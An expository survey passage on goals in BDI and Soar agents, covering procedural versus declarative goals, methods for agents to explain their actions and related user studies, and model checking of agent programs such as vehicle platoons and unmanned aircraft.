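Even before any learning, the goal stack doesn't show everything that shapes the agent's behavior. Rosenbloom and colleagues point out that if the only operator in the eight puzzle slides a tile, the agent will never lift a tile off the board, although no goal forbids it. This is the same kind of hidden constraint as the preference for saving fuel in OASIS, the air-traffic system. Long-term goals may also be kept outside the stack, in a separate store of facts, until a rule retrieves them. Learning adds further influences through chunks, which no engineer wrote, and through reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences to bring in more reward. These preferences can determine which operator is selected when the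 other preferences don't.

### Soar's stack and a BDI intention stack

A BDI agent's intention stack grows when a step in its plan is a subgoal, so the stack's depth reflects how engineers divided up the task. Soar's stack grows when the agent's rules aren't enough for it to continue. Except when the agent is waiting for a slow action, the stack's depth reflects gaps in those rules. Practice makes the stack shallower, so a short stack may mean that the task is simple or that the agent has done it before.

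The BDI stack holds more of the agent's future steps than Soar's does. While the agent going home was checking the departure board, its stack already held the later steps of catching the train and walking home. Soar's stack holds only the operator selected at each level, so `put-down` doesn't appear until `pick-up` has finished. Planning ahead doesn't change this, because according to the Soar documentation, planning produces rules that prefer or avoid certain operators, not a list of steps to follow.

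Soar's goal stack records more of an agent's deliberation than the BDI interpreter, which chose the train in a single step without recording why. If a Soar agent couldn't choose between the train and the bus, it would create a substate that recorded the tie and the two candidates, and an observer could watch it compare them.

The stacks also differ in what they show about commitment. A BDI plan can stay on the stack after its context condition stops being true. Soar has no separate record of commitments. It deselects an operator as soon as the rule that proposed it no longer matches the situation, or when the preferences change in favour of another operator. An observer who sees `move-block` in the stack can conclude that the agent's rules currently favour moving the block, but not that the agent will keep trying to move it if the situation changes.

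## Does a goal in these systems describe an outcome or only name a procedure?

In most classical BDI programs, a goal is a name that triggers certain plans, and the program does not record the outcome that the name stands for. Similarly, a structure labelled "goal" in Soar does nothing unless a rule tests it. In 1976, before either design existed, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to researchers giving their programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", as Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He argued that until a researcher shows that the program deserves the name, he is "merely begging the question" and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the program's main loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something.

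BDI programs are a good place to try this, because their goals are symbols in a text file and anyone can replace them.

### Goals as events

Winikoff and Cranefield write that the key concepts of a working BDI system are beliefs, events and plans, not goals, because a new goal is just another event. PRS, AgentSpeak(L) and JACK all work roughly this way. Agent Oriented Software's *JACK Intelligent Agents Agent Manual* (2005) covers goals in its chapter on events, where `BDIGoalEvent` is one of several event classes. That chapter defines an event as successful if the plan it started has succeeded, without reference to the plan's intended outcome.

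Researchers call a goal that only names a procedure a procedural goal, or "goal to do". A declarative goal, or "goal to be", states a condition that the agent should make true. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) say that the perform goal, a common procedural type, is usually just a name used to select a plan.

The division isn't perfectly clean. In AgentSpeak(L), an achievement goal officially stands for a state of the world in which some statement is true, but in practice it just starts a plan. PRS went a little further by checking whether a goal's condition already held before it ran any plans, as Braubach and Pokahr report in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* (2009). A PRS agent that was already at home would therefore not set off for home. In JACK, statements such as `@achieve` and `@insist` take a condition and a goal event as separate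 arguments, so a programmer can supply a condition, but only alongside the goal event.

### A renaming test

Here is the plan library for going home again, with McDermott's kind of symbol in place of each goal's name:

```
+!g0034 : train_imminent
    <- walk_to_station; !g0035; catch_train; walk_home.

+!g0034 : not raining & have_bicycle
    <- cycle_home.

+!g0034 : true
    <- walk_to_bus_stop; check_buses; catch_bus; walk_home.

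+!g0035 : true
    <- read_departure_board; check_on_time.
```

If the request that starts the agent also uses `g0034`, the agent behaves as before. The interpreter only compares the symbol in an event with the symbols in the plans' triggers, so any symbol works if both use it. A person can guess what `g0034` is for only by reading the actions in the plans.

Now restore the old name and change the plans instead. Suppose this is the only plan left for going home:

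```
+!go_home : true
    <- walk_to_pub.
```

The agent gains the goal `go_home`, walks to the pub and stops. The action succeeds, so the plan and the goal event succeed too. A log of the run would list `go_home` as achieved, and the interpreter would have worked correctly.

A procedural goal still influences behaviour. If someone replaces `go_home` in the event queue with `go_to_work`, and the library has plans for `go_to_work`, the agent will do something different. But whether it ends up at work depends on how accurately the engineer named the plan.

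Renaming affects a declarative goal differently. Suppose the goal is the condition `at(home)`, and a positioning sensor adds `at(home)` to the belief base when the agent arrives. If someone renames the condition to `g0034` in the goal and the plans but not in the sensor's code, the agent will reach home, find no entry for `g0034` among its beliefs and keep trying to get there. Renaming the sensor's entry too would fix this. The particular word still doesn't matter, but a declarative goal has to use the same word as something outside the plan library, and that link makes this goal about being at home.

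### Pursue *s* by plans *P*, and fail if *f*

Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), proposed a goal that has both parts. They write it as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), where *s* is the success condition, *P* is a set of plans and *f* is a failure condition. Both conditions are logical statements about the agent's beliefs, and they must not be able to hold together. The agent handles such a goal as follows:

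1. If *s* or *f* already holds, it stops without acting.
2. Otherwise it runs *P*, and it stops partway if *s* or *f* becomes true.
3. If *P* ends and neither condition holds, it runs *P* again.

The goal succeeds if the agent stops because *s* holds, and fails if it stops because *f* holds. A plan's own success or failure no longer determines whether the goal succeeds. The programmer can also use *f* to set the agent's commitment strategy. For example, if *f* can never hold, the agent is blindly committed.

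Winikoff and colleagues derived this construct from five properties expected of a rational agent's goals in earlier theories. The goals should be persistent, not yet achieved, possible, consistent with one another and known to the agent. The stopping rules provide the first three, using *f* as a proxy for impossibility. The agent also keeps a list of its current goals, so it knows what they are and can compare them for consistency.

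Their example is a hungry cat with the goal Goal(*atfood*, *findfood*, *nofood*). The success condition is that there is food at some place and the cat is at that place:

*atfood* ≡ ∃X. foodat(X) ∧ location(X)

The failure condition is that there is no food anywhere. The plans in *findfood* survey the room, work out a route and follow it. The cat knows there is food on the table and decides to jump onto a chair and from there to the table.

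Suppose a person moves the chair while the cat is on it, so that the cat can't reach the table. The plan has failed, but the cat hasn't reached the food and the food is still there, so it works out another route, from the chair to a shelf, along the shelf and down to the table. A cat with a procedural goal might do this too, since most BDI interpreters try another plan when one fails. The two kinds of goal differ once every plan has failed. A procedural goal fails with its last plan, which is why the agent going home would have given up beside a taxi rank, whereas Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) starts again with the full set of plans. This helps if the situation improves, but if it doesn't and *f* never becomes true, the agent will repeat the same useless plans forever.

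If the cat happens to find food on the shelf, *atfood* becomes true, so it abandons the rest of the route and eats. It stops there only because the programmer wrote the condition as food "at some place". If the condition had been food on the table, the cat would have kept going. A cat with a procedural goal would also have kept going, because its plan still had steps left.

In the last case, the person moves the food instead of the chair. Every jump goes as planned, but the cat lands on a table with no food. A procedural goal counts as achieved at this point, so the cat drops it without having eaten. If the goal has the success condition, the cat finds that *atfood* is false and starts looking again.

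### What an agent can't work out from a name

An agent that has only a name for its goal can't check whether it has achieved the goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two of its goals conflict. Winikoff and colleagues say these checks are the main things it loses. Such an agent also can't tell a failed plan from a failed goal, except by assuming that the goal has failed when it has no plans left to try.

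Conflicts are the hardest of these to detect, because they often depend on which plans the agent chooses. Suppose the cat wants to eat and to scratch the table, and there is food on both the table and the shelf. It can do both at once if it eats from the table, but not if it eats from the shelf. Winikoff and colleagues suggest listing, for each goal, the subgoals that every choice of plans would require and those that some choice might require. Two goals are certain to be compatible if none of their possible subgoals conflict, and certain to conflict if any of their required subgoals do. Otherwise, the agent has to choose its plans carefully. It decides whether two subgoals conflict by comparing their success and failure conditions, for instance to see whether achieving one would make the other fail. It can't do this for procedural goals, because they don't have these conditions.

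A program can do some useful reasoning about goals without success conditions. Driving to the beach and driving to the garage may both require buying petrol, and a program could discover this by finding the same subgoal name in both sets of plans. It could also add up resources. If 50 units of energy are available, a goal that needs 20 can be pursued with either of two subgoals that need 25 each, but not with both, so the program has to total the requirements instead of comparing them in pairs.

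Braubach and Pokahr add that PRS agents could not set a goal aside and resume it later, or cancel one already in progress, because their goals existed only as events inside running plans. For the same reason, they could not keep a goal they had no plan for, such as wanting a favourite football team to win. Keeping such a goal would be useful even while the agent could do nothing to achieve it, because the agent could avoid acting against it and could take up a suitable plan if one became available.

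### The gap between the logic and the programs

In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic, a goal is always a statement φ about how the world should be, and the formulas for the commitment strategies all refer to φ. A procedural goal has no such statement, so the formulas can't be applied to it directly. The interpreter can instead count a goal as achieved when a plan finishes and as impossible when no plan remains. But a plan can finish without producing the intended outcome, and an agent can run out of plans while the outcome is still possible. A theorem about agents that drop achieved goals therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent that drops goals when its plans finish.

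In BDI theory, an agent first decides what to achieve and then how to achieve it. Morreale, Bonura and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, describe how AgentSpeak(L) and 3APL lose this separation. Goals are events in AgentSpeak(L) and procedures in 3APL. In both languages an intention is a plan in progress, so committing to an end is the same as carrying out a means. By 1995, Rao and Georgeff were already answering complaints from many builders of BDI systems that the logics had little practical relevance.

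Both ways of talking about goals are still in use. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) introduces BDI goals as states of the environment that the agent is trying to bring about. In the documentation of JaKtA, a newer BDI language, goals drive behaviour by activating plans, and the example of something to achieve is `chargeBattery`, which names an activity rather than a condition such as "the battery is full". A reader who has learned the 2024 definition might wrongly expect the agent to check whether the battery is full.

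### Why engineers used procedural goals

Engineers had good reasons to accept these limits. Looking up plans by name is fast, which matters when the surroundings change quickly. Success conditions add work while a plan is running. In Winikoff and colleagues' rules, checking the success condition *s* and the failure condition *f* takes priority over every other step.

Procedural goals also discourage engineers from giving an agent goals it can do nothing about. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a goal to make it stop raining. An agent with a purely declarative version could reliably check whether it was still raining but would have no way to act. When a goal exists only as a trigger for plans, someone has usually written a plan for it. Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) keeps this benefit by making the plans part of the goal, although Braubach and Pokahr's example of a football supporter suggests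 that this requirement is too strict.

For some tasks, a procedural goal is the right kind. If a robot's job is to ring a bell at noon, the job is done when the robot has rung the bell.

### GOAL and a common form for goals

The programming language GOAL, by Koen Hindriks and colleagues, has treated goals as conditions from the start. As Winikoff and colleagues describe it, a GOAL agent can't have a goal that its beliefs already imply, or one that no situation could satisfy. It can have contradictory goals, such as a lamp being on and the same lamp being off, because it may achieve them at different times. For the same reason, having the goals *a* and *b* separately doesn't imply having the goal of *a* and *b* together. The drawback of the early version was that plans could not contain sequences of steps, so an agent could only react to its current situation.

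By 2008, agent languages had several types of goal with overlapping names, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues proposed a common form for them. In their scheme, a goal is either active or suspended, and it has a plan, which may be empty. It also has two sets of rules that tell the agent when to activate, suspend or drop it. The agent checks one set while the goal still has an unfinished plan and the other when it has none. Different rules produce different types of goal:

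| Type of goal | Rules while a plan is unfinished | Rules when there is no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal | Drop if *s* or *f* holds | Activate; drop if *s* or *f* holds |
| Achievement goal that lets plans finish | None | Activate; drop if *s* or *f* holds |
| Perform goal | None | Activate; drop if a plan for it has just succeeded |
| Reactive maintenance goal for φ | None | Activate if φ is false; suspend if φ is true |

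The second and third rows have the same structure. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that a perform goal is an achievement goal whose success condition is "my plan has succeeded" and whose failure condition never holds. On this account, a procedural goal has a condition, but it concerns the agent's own activity. In the bare-table case, a cat with a perform goal would have met its condition, while a cat with an achievement goal would not.

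Researchers disagree about when a perform goal ends. In Dennis, Farwer and colleagues' *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages* (2007), the agent removes the goal as soon as it has added a plan's steps to the intention. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prefer to keep the goal until a plan has run to the end. Someone who sees a perform goal disappear therefore needs to know the platform's rule before concluding that the agent has done anything. The disappearance of an achievement goal is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the agent dropped the goal because of its success condition *s* or its failure condition *f*.

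Researchers also disagree about what a goal is in general. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define it as a representation of the courses of events that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. Braubach and Pokahr object to requiring effort, because an agent may have a goal and be able to do nothing but wait. They would rather list the useful properties of goals than define the concept strictly.

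### What a success condition leaves open

In Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), the success condition determines when the agent stops, but not what it does before then. If someone changes the cat's success condition from being at food to being at water and leaves the plans alone, the cat will still go to the food. It will then find that it isn't at water and run the same plans again. Winikoff and colleagues intend every plan in *P* to achieve *s*, but the programmer has to ensure this. They left deriving new plans from *s* to future work. Until an agent can do that, a reader who wants to know where the cat will go has to read the plans as well as the condition.

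The agent also checks *s* against its beliefs, which may be false. The cat on the bare table recovers only if it notices that the food has gone. If it still believes there is food on the table, it believes *atfood* when it lands there and drops the goal. Winikoff and colleagues' formal results about their rules assume that a condition holds in the world exactly when it follows from the agent's beliefs. In Morreale and colleagues' framework, PRACTIONIST, a goal has likewise succeeded if the agent believes its success condition, and they state that such beliefs need not be true.

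The failure condition has the same weakness. In a program that treats missing beliefs as false, *nofood* holds for a cat that hasn't yet looked around, so the cat drops its goal before trying to achieve it.

An agent's own plans can also write the beliefs that its goals depend on. In the sample cat program, the plan for jumping updates the cat's recorded location without a sensor to confirm where the cat landed. The cat also has a larger goal of not being hungry, which it pursues by reaching food and eating it. After the cat eats, a plan deletes `hungry` from the belief base. If someone replaced the whole plan for satisfying hunger with that deletion, the program would immediately count the goal as achieved, and the cat would never eat. This is the declarative version of `go_home` leading to the pub. The goal's name and success condition would both look right, so a reader would have to inspect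 the plan to find the problem. Letting only sensors write the beliefs used in success conditions would prevent this fault, though sensors can be wrong too.

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee good behaviour either. Winikoff and Cranefield describe a traffic controller that achieves a goal by turning every light at a junction green. The execution is successful, because the actions worked and the agent met its goal, but the behaviour is incorrect. A goal that no car should be waiting at a red light, for instance, would be met this way. An execution can also fail when failure is the correct result. If an accident has blocked a key bridge, a controller trying to route cars across it ought to fail. Whether a run was correct depends on a specification of what people wanted, and the agent's goal may contain only part of it.

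The obvious repair is to add a second goal, that crossing directions are never green together. An engineer has to think of this goal first, and it is awkward to implement because it is a maintenance goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that preventing a violation may require the agent to refrain from certain actions, which takes more advanced reasoning than their rules can easily express. The reactive version in the table fits their scheme, but it becomes active only once the agent believes the condition is false, which at the junction means after both directions have turned green.

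## How well can an agent with explicit goals explain what it did?

A BDI agent can often explain an action accurately because its interpreter chose the action using goals and beliefs that a program can look up afterwards. But the explanation is only as accurate as the records of those goals and beliefs, and people don't always find accurate explanations helpful.

People explain their own actions in similar terms. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes three kinds of reason that people give: desires, beliefs and "valuings", which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, draws on his research and presents a method for explaining a BDI agent's actions using all three.

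### Finding the reasons in a goal-plan tree

The method works on a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan branches into its actions and subgoals. For the agent going home, `go_home` is at the top, with the train, bicycle and bus plans below it.

Suppose someone asks this agent why it walked to the bus stop after finding that the train was late. Slightly simplified, the method builds an answer like this:

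1. Find the action in the tree and go up to the goal it served. Walking to the bus stop was part of going home by bus. The method leaves out the broader goal of going home, because the narrower one is more informative.
2. Add the beliefs that made the plan applicable. The bus plan always applies, so there is nothing to add.
3. Add the beliefs that ruled out other plans. It was raining, which ruled out the bicycle.
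4. Add any plans that had already failed. The agent had tried the train.
5. If other plans were still available, add the reason for preferring this one. Here there were none.

The agent would reply, roughly, "I wanted to go home by bus, it was raining, and I had already tried the train without success." The agent needs a log as well as the tree to produce this answer, because the rain may have stopped by the time anyone asks. The method can also explain an action by what it made possible later, for example that the agent paid at a shop in order to get coffee.

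Full answers can become long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that used its own staff card to get free coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine in her office was absent. The answer to "why your own card and not someone else's?" keeps only two, that the agent had a card and that it preferred using its own, because the method drops whatever the two options have in common. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical length of these contrastive answers stayed roughly constant once full answers had more than ten parts. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer the same kind of question for AgentSpeak programs, using the plans' triggers and context conditions and a log of the run.

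### What a faithful explanation leaves out

An explanation is faithful if what it mentions did produce the action. The goal and beliefs in the bus-stop answer meet this standard because the interpreter used them to select the plan. A language model's account of its own reasoning, however, may not match what produced its behaviour.

Preferences are harder to report accurately. When the agent first left the office, the bus plan was also available, so a full account of why it walked to the station has to explain why it chose the train. By default, Winikoff's 2026 definition treats the chosen plan as preferred to any other available plan, so the agent would reply that it preferred the train. But if the interpreter took the first applicable plan in the file, the agent had no such preference and the reply is false. The definition includes a separate type of choice for plans tried in a fixed order,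 which adds no preference to the answer. The engineer has to mark the choice correctly in the tree for this to work.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, the engineer writes down the agent's preferences as a ranking of quality, cost and distance, which are recorded for each way of getting coffee. The agent can then explain that it went to the shop because the coffee there is best and quality matters most. This explanation is faithful as long as the interpreter uses the same ranking to choose what the agent does.

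The wording of the answer also depends on the names in the tree. The agent whose only plan for `go_home` leads to the pub would explain that it walked to the pub because it wanted to go home. This explanation is faithful to the program but misleads anyone who takes the words literally.

An explanation also can't account for plans that nobody wrote. In Winikoff's definition, the alternative in a contrastive question has to be in the tree. If asked why it didn't take a taxi, the agent going home could report at most that it had no plan to take one. Similarly, an explanation taken from the plans of OASIS, the air-traffic system, would have left out its unrecorded preference for saving fuel.

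This missing information is part of what Malle calls causal history, meaning how a person came to have their reasons. He separates it from the reasons themselves, as Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*. For a BDI agent, much of the causal history consists of decisions that engineers made before the program ran. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, describes a system that lets a programmer keep asking "why?" about each answer. The questioning ends at the top-level goal, where the system answers "because that was the initial goal that you specified". Someone who wants to know why the bus plan exists, or why it comes last, has to ask the engineer.

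### Replaying a decision

Soar has no plan library from which to read a goal-plan tree, so explaining a Soar agent's decision takes a different method. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an addition to the simulated fighter pilot TacAir-Soar that let it answer questions after a mission, as human pilots customarily do. A user selected an event from a mission summary and asked why the agent had acted as it did or why it had held a particular belief.

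Debrief recorded what had changed in working memory at each important decision. It didn't log every rule that fired, because a typical run involved more than 6,000 firings, and earlier systems that explained themselves from such logs had given people too much detail about the program and too little about its reasons. When someone asked about a decision, Debrief reconstructed the situation and ran the decision again, disconnected from the flight simulator. If the agent made the same choice, Debrief removed one feature of the situation at a time and reran the decision. Any feature whose removal changed the choice counted as a reason.

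In Johnson's example, the agent had started using its weapons against another aircraft. Debrief needed seven altered replays to find the facts that mattered, including that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack and that the agent had already chosen an interception path. The replays also showed that the agent would have flown closer in a slightly different situation. The user could then ask why the agent believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The answer was that the agent had identified the aircraft electronically and a radar plane had confirmed the identification.

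Debrief provides a strong test of faithfulness because it checks whether each reason made a difference, much like changing a goal record to see whether the behaviour changes. The test can also work after chunking has removed the substates in which the agent originally reasoned, since the learned rules still respond to particular features of the situation.

The method can miss reasons too. Johnson notes that Debrief may not detect that a decision depended on the absence of something, such as a second enemy aircraft, unless the programmer represents the absence with an explicit value. Debrief also removes features one at a time, so when either of two facts would have been enough for the same choice, removing one changes nothing and Debrief would count neither as a reason.

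Debrief could explain 66 types of event. Johnson reports that fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and building confidence in it, though the paper gives no measurements. The pilots often wanted to question the beliefs mentioned in an answer, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs.

### Goals, beliefs or preferences?

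The pilots' questions suggest that one short reason is often not enough, and later user studies mostly agree. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 30 people rated explanations of 11 actions by an agent that cooked pancakes. Each group of ten saw explanations that followed one rule: name the goal directly above the action in the agent's goal tree, the belief that made the action possible, or the next goal or action. Explanations that named the goal above the action were rated slightly higher on average, but the best rule depended on the action, and three actions were rated as better explained by what came next. When participants composed their own explanations from parts of the tree, every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. For steps in a sequence, Broekens and colleagues recommend adding the belief that made the step possible.

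Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) asked 20 people which of four types of explanation would be most useful to trainees working with simulated characters. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports that participants hardly ever chose the type that explained an action by what it made possible later. In the pancake results, however, the next step was sometimes the best explanation, so the usefulness of this type may depend on the task.

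Neither study tested explanations based on preferences, which turned out to matter more than goals or beliefs when an agent had several options. In the first study reported in *Why Bad Coffee?*, 109 people recruited online read about an agent that got coffee from one of three places, and ranked five explanations of its choice. They favoured one that combined beliefs with a preference and one that compared the options in concrete terms, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Both ranked above an explanation made up only of beliefs and one that combined the goal with the beliefs that made the chosen action possible. A vague statement that this was the best coffee available usually ranked last.

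In Winikoff and Sidorenko's study, participants ranked five explanations of why SAM, an imaginary phone assistant, had unexpectedly bought its owner a bus ticket home. Including a preference, such as the bus being faster, multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied them by about 2.3 and including goals by about 1.7, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant. Participants liked the combination of preferences and beliefs best. The explanation that also included goals and a forward-looking reason did worse, but it was also the longest, so its content, its length or both could be responsible.

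These results make sense if people mainly want to know what they can't already guess. SAM's owner knows that the assistant is trying to get them home, so naming that goal adds little. In the pancake study, the purpose of a single step may have been less obvious. People also differ in the explanations they prefer. *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared goals with beliefs in a robot's explanations to children and adults. Kaptein's later dissertation, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, summarises this work and argues for tailoring explanations to the listener because individuals prefer different types.

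### Liked, trusted and true

A preferred explanation doesn't necessarily increase trust. Winikoff's 2026 study analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They read three scenarios for each machine, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Later, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions directly. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant difference in the last two. Yet people who had read the scenarios with contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those who had read them with full ones. On a five-point scale, the contrastive group's median trust scores were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for the full-explanation group.

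Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated. Other studies have also found mixed effects. Kaptein reports that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often when it doesn't explain them. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues found that explanations improved people's experience of working with an agent but did not always improve the team's performance.

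None of the ranking and trust studies tested whether people could tell a true explanation from a false one. Participants judged sentences about SAM, an imaginary program. If a real assistant had bought the ticket because its maker earned a commission, participants would presumably have liked the sentence about the bus being faster just as much. An explanation that increases trust would also do harm if the machine were faulty, though Winikoff describes the machines in the 2026 study as trustworthy.

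An explanation used to find faults has to be true, and it helps if the reader can question each part of it. Winikoff's 2017 system for AgentSpeak follows an earlier tool for ordinary programs. The earlier tool's developers found that it could cut debugging time to an eighth for users of one programming language. Winikoff demonstrated the agent version on an example but did not test it with programmers.

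In the example, an agent has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. Near the end it picks up a blue block, then goes to a second blue block and fails to pick it up because it is already holding the first. The programmer asks why it tried. Part of the answer is that the second block was the right colour and the agent believed it wasn't holding that block. This is true and sounds sensible, so a user might well have accepted it. The programmer asks when that belief became true and learns that it had been true since the start of the run. The programmer then sees that the context condition checked whether the agent was holding that particular block, when it should have checked whether the agent was holding any block.

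## What can be proved or tested about an agent whose goals are written down?

An explanation covers a run that has already happened, but anyone deciding whether to let an agent fly an aircraft also needs to know about future runs. Engineers can try to prove that a statement holds in every possible run, or they can test some runs and check the results. Explicit goals and beliefs help a good deal with proof but much less with testing, because an agent can pursue one clearly written goal in an enormous number of ways.

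### Exploring every reachable state

Model checking is an automatic method of proof. Engineers write down a property that a program should have, and a second program, the model checker, explores every state the program can reach. A state is a complete snapshot of the program's memory, which for the agent going home includes its beliefs, event queue and intention stack. When more than one thing could happen next, such as the departure board showing a delay or not, the model checker follows one possibility and later returns to the others. If it finds a run that breaks the property, it stops and prints that run. If it explores every state without finding one, the property holds in every run.

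Suppose the property to check is that the agent never sets off by bicycle while it believes it is raining. The context condition of the bicycle plan doesn't guarantee this, because the interpreter tests that condition only when it selects the plan. If the agent could learn of a shower between selecting the plan and setting off, the model checker would find a run in which this happens. Testing might take a long time to produce the same case.

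The method's weakness is the number of states it must check. Ten yes-or-no sensor reports allow 1,024 combinations at a single moment, and every later moment multiplies the possibilities. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, call this "state space explosion" the main factor limiting model checkers.

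According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant work on model checking BDI programs translated a variant of AgentSpeak(L) into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker. Louise Dennis, Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and others later built Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which executes the agent program itself instead of translating it. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take a different branch. Dennis and colleagues designed their common layer for BDI languages partly so that one model checker could serve several of them.

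### Properties that mention beliefs and goals

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define the language in which engineers write properties for AJPF. It combines operators for time, such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), with operators for the agent's records:

- B *f*: *f* follows from the agent's beliefs.
- G *f*: *f* is in the agent's set of goals.
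- I *f*: *f* is in the set of goals and the agent has selected a plan for it.
- A *f*: the agent's action *f* was the last one to change its environment.

One of their examples concerns a search-and-rescue robot:

B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

A robot that believes it has found a trapped person will eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them.

The operators for beliefs, goals and intentions here refer to the agent's own data structures, unlike those in Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic, so a proved property holds of the program and not only of a theory about it. This is a large practical benefit of keeping separate, labelled records. But the goal operator, G, only checks whether a label is present. If the only plan for `go_home` takes the agent somewhere else, a proof that it always has the goal `go_home` at six o'clock does not show that it will go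 home. Properties about actions, or about beliefs that come from sensors, are less affected by this problem.

### A platoon of vehicles

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, used AJPF on road convoys in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. Each vehicle has a BDI agent written in Gwendolen, a language designed for verification. A vehicle that wants to join must ask the leader and wait for agreement before it changes lane. In slightly simplified notation, one property was:

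□(G join_platoon ∧ ¬B leader_agreed) → □¬A change_lane

Kamali and colleagues proved that if a vehicle has the goal of joining but never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. The lane-changing plan has the leader's agreement in its context condition, and the proof shows that no other plan or order of events leads to a lane change without that belief. A vehicle that never did anything would also satisfy this property, so they proved a second one: a vehicle eventually begins to change lane if its requests always lead eventually to an agreement and it isn't already in the right lane.

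Verifying the agent took around 12 hours. AJPF was too slow to check a whole platoon and could not handle timing, so Kamali and colleagues also built a simplified model of a leader and three followers, with clocks but without beliefs or goals. Another model checker, Uppaal, verified properties of this model in less than three seconds, including that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. They built the model by hand, so the combined result depends on the model matching the agents' code. They checked the match in part by extracting statements about behaviour from the model and verifying them on the code.

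The verified agent had no procedure for keeping the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, or for dissolving it if the delay was permanent. Adding these two procedures created so many states that AJPF could not verify any property. The proof therefore did not cover the agent's plans for some of the most dangerous situations. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) extended the method to the road space that each vehicle needs or claims, but still described AJPF as resource-heavy.

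### An error in an aircraft's fuel beliefs

Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties for their agent, which controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft. They based these mainly on the UK's Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about what a competent pilot would do. One property requires the agent to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete, which amounts to blind commitment. A model checker can therefore establish which commitment strategy a program follows. Without one, a person would have to work through the interpreter and the plans to find out.

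The most instructive result was a failed proof. The property required the agent to delete every belief about its fuel level eventually:

□(B fuel_level → ◇¬B fuel_level)

After 5 minutes and 41 seconds, having explored 28 states, AJPF found a run in which the agent kept an old fuel reading. The agent received fuel readings at three points in its mission but deleted them at only two. It could therefore hold two different fuel readings at once and approve a route for which it didn't have enough fuel. Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the scenario.

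After Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion, AJPF verified the property in just under two hours. It explored only 365 new states but executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions to do so.

### What the proofs leave open

These proofs concern the agent's decisions. Dennis and colleagues propose checking □B ¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, instead of the ideal □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. They argue that nobody can verify a system together with all of its surroundings, and that any attempt hides assumptions inside a model. Their method gives the agent every combination of perceptions, including combinations that would never occur. The guarantee about its choices therefore holds whatever the sensors report, but it doesn't cover whether those reports are true.

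Webster and colleagues examined a collision rule that requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. They verified that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. The proof does not cover the turn itself, which depends on a route planner and flight controls that the proof assumes will work.

The proof also assumes an accurate sensor. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an earlier study of a simpler controller by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, modelled a sensor that correctly identified 95 per cent of approaching aircraft. When the sensor missed one, the controller stayed in normal flight. A BDI agent with the same sensor would also fly straight on, and it would still satisfy the property about intruders, because it wouldn't believe there was one.

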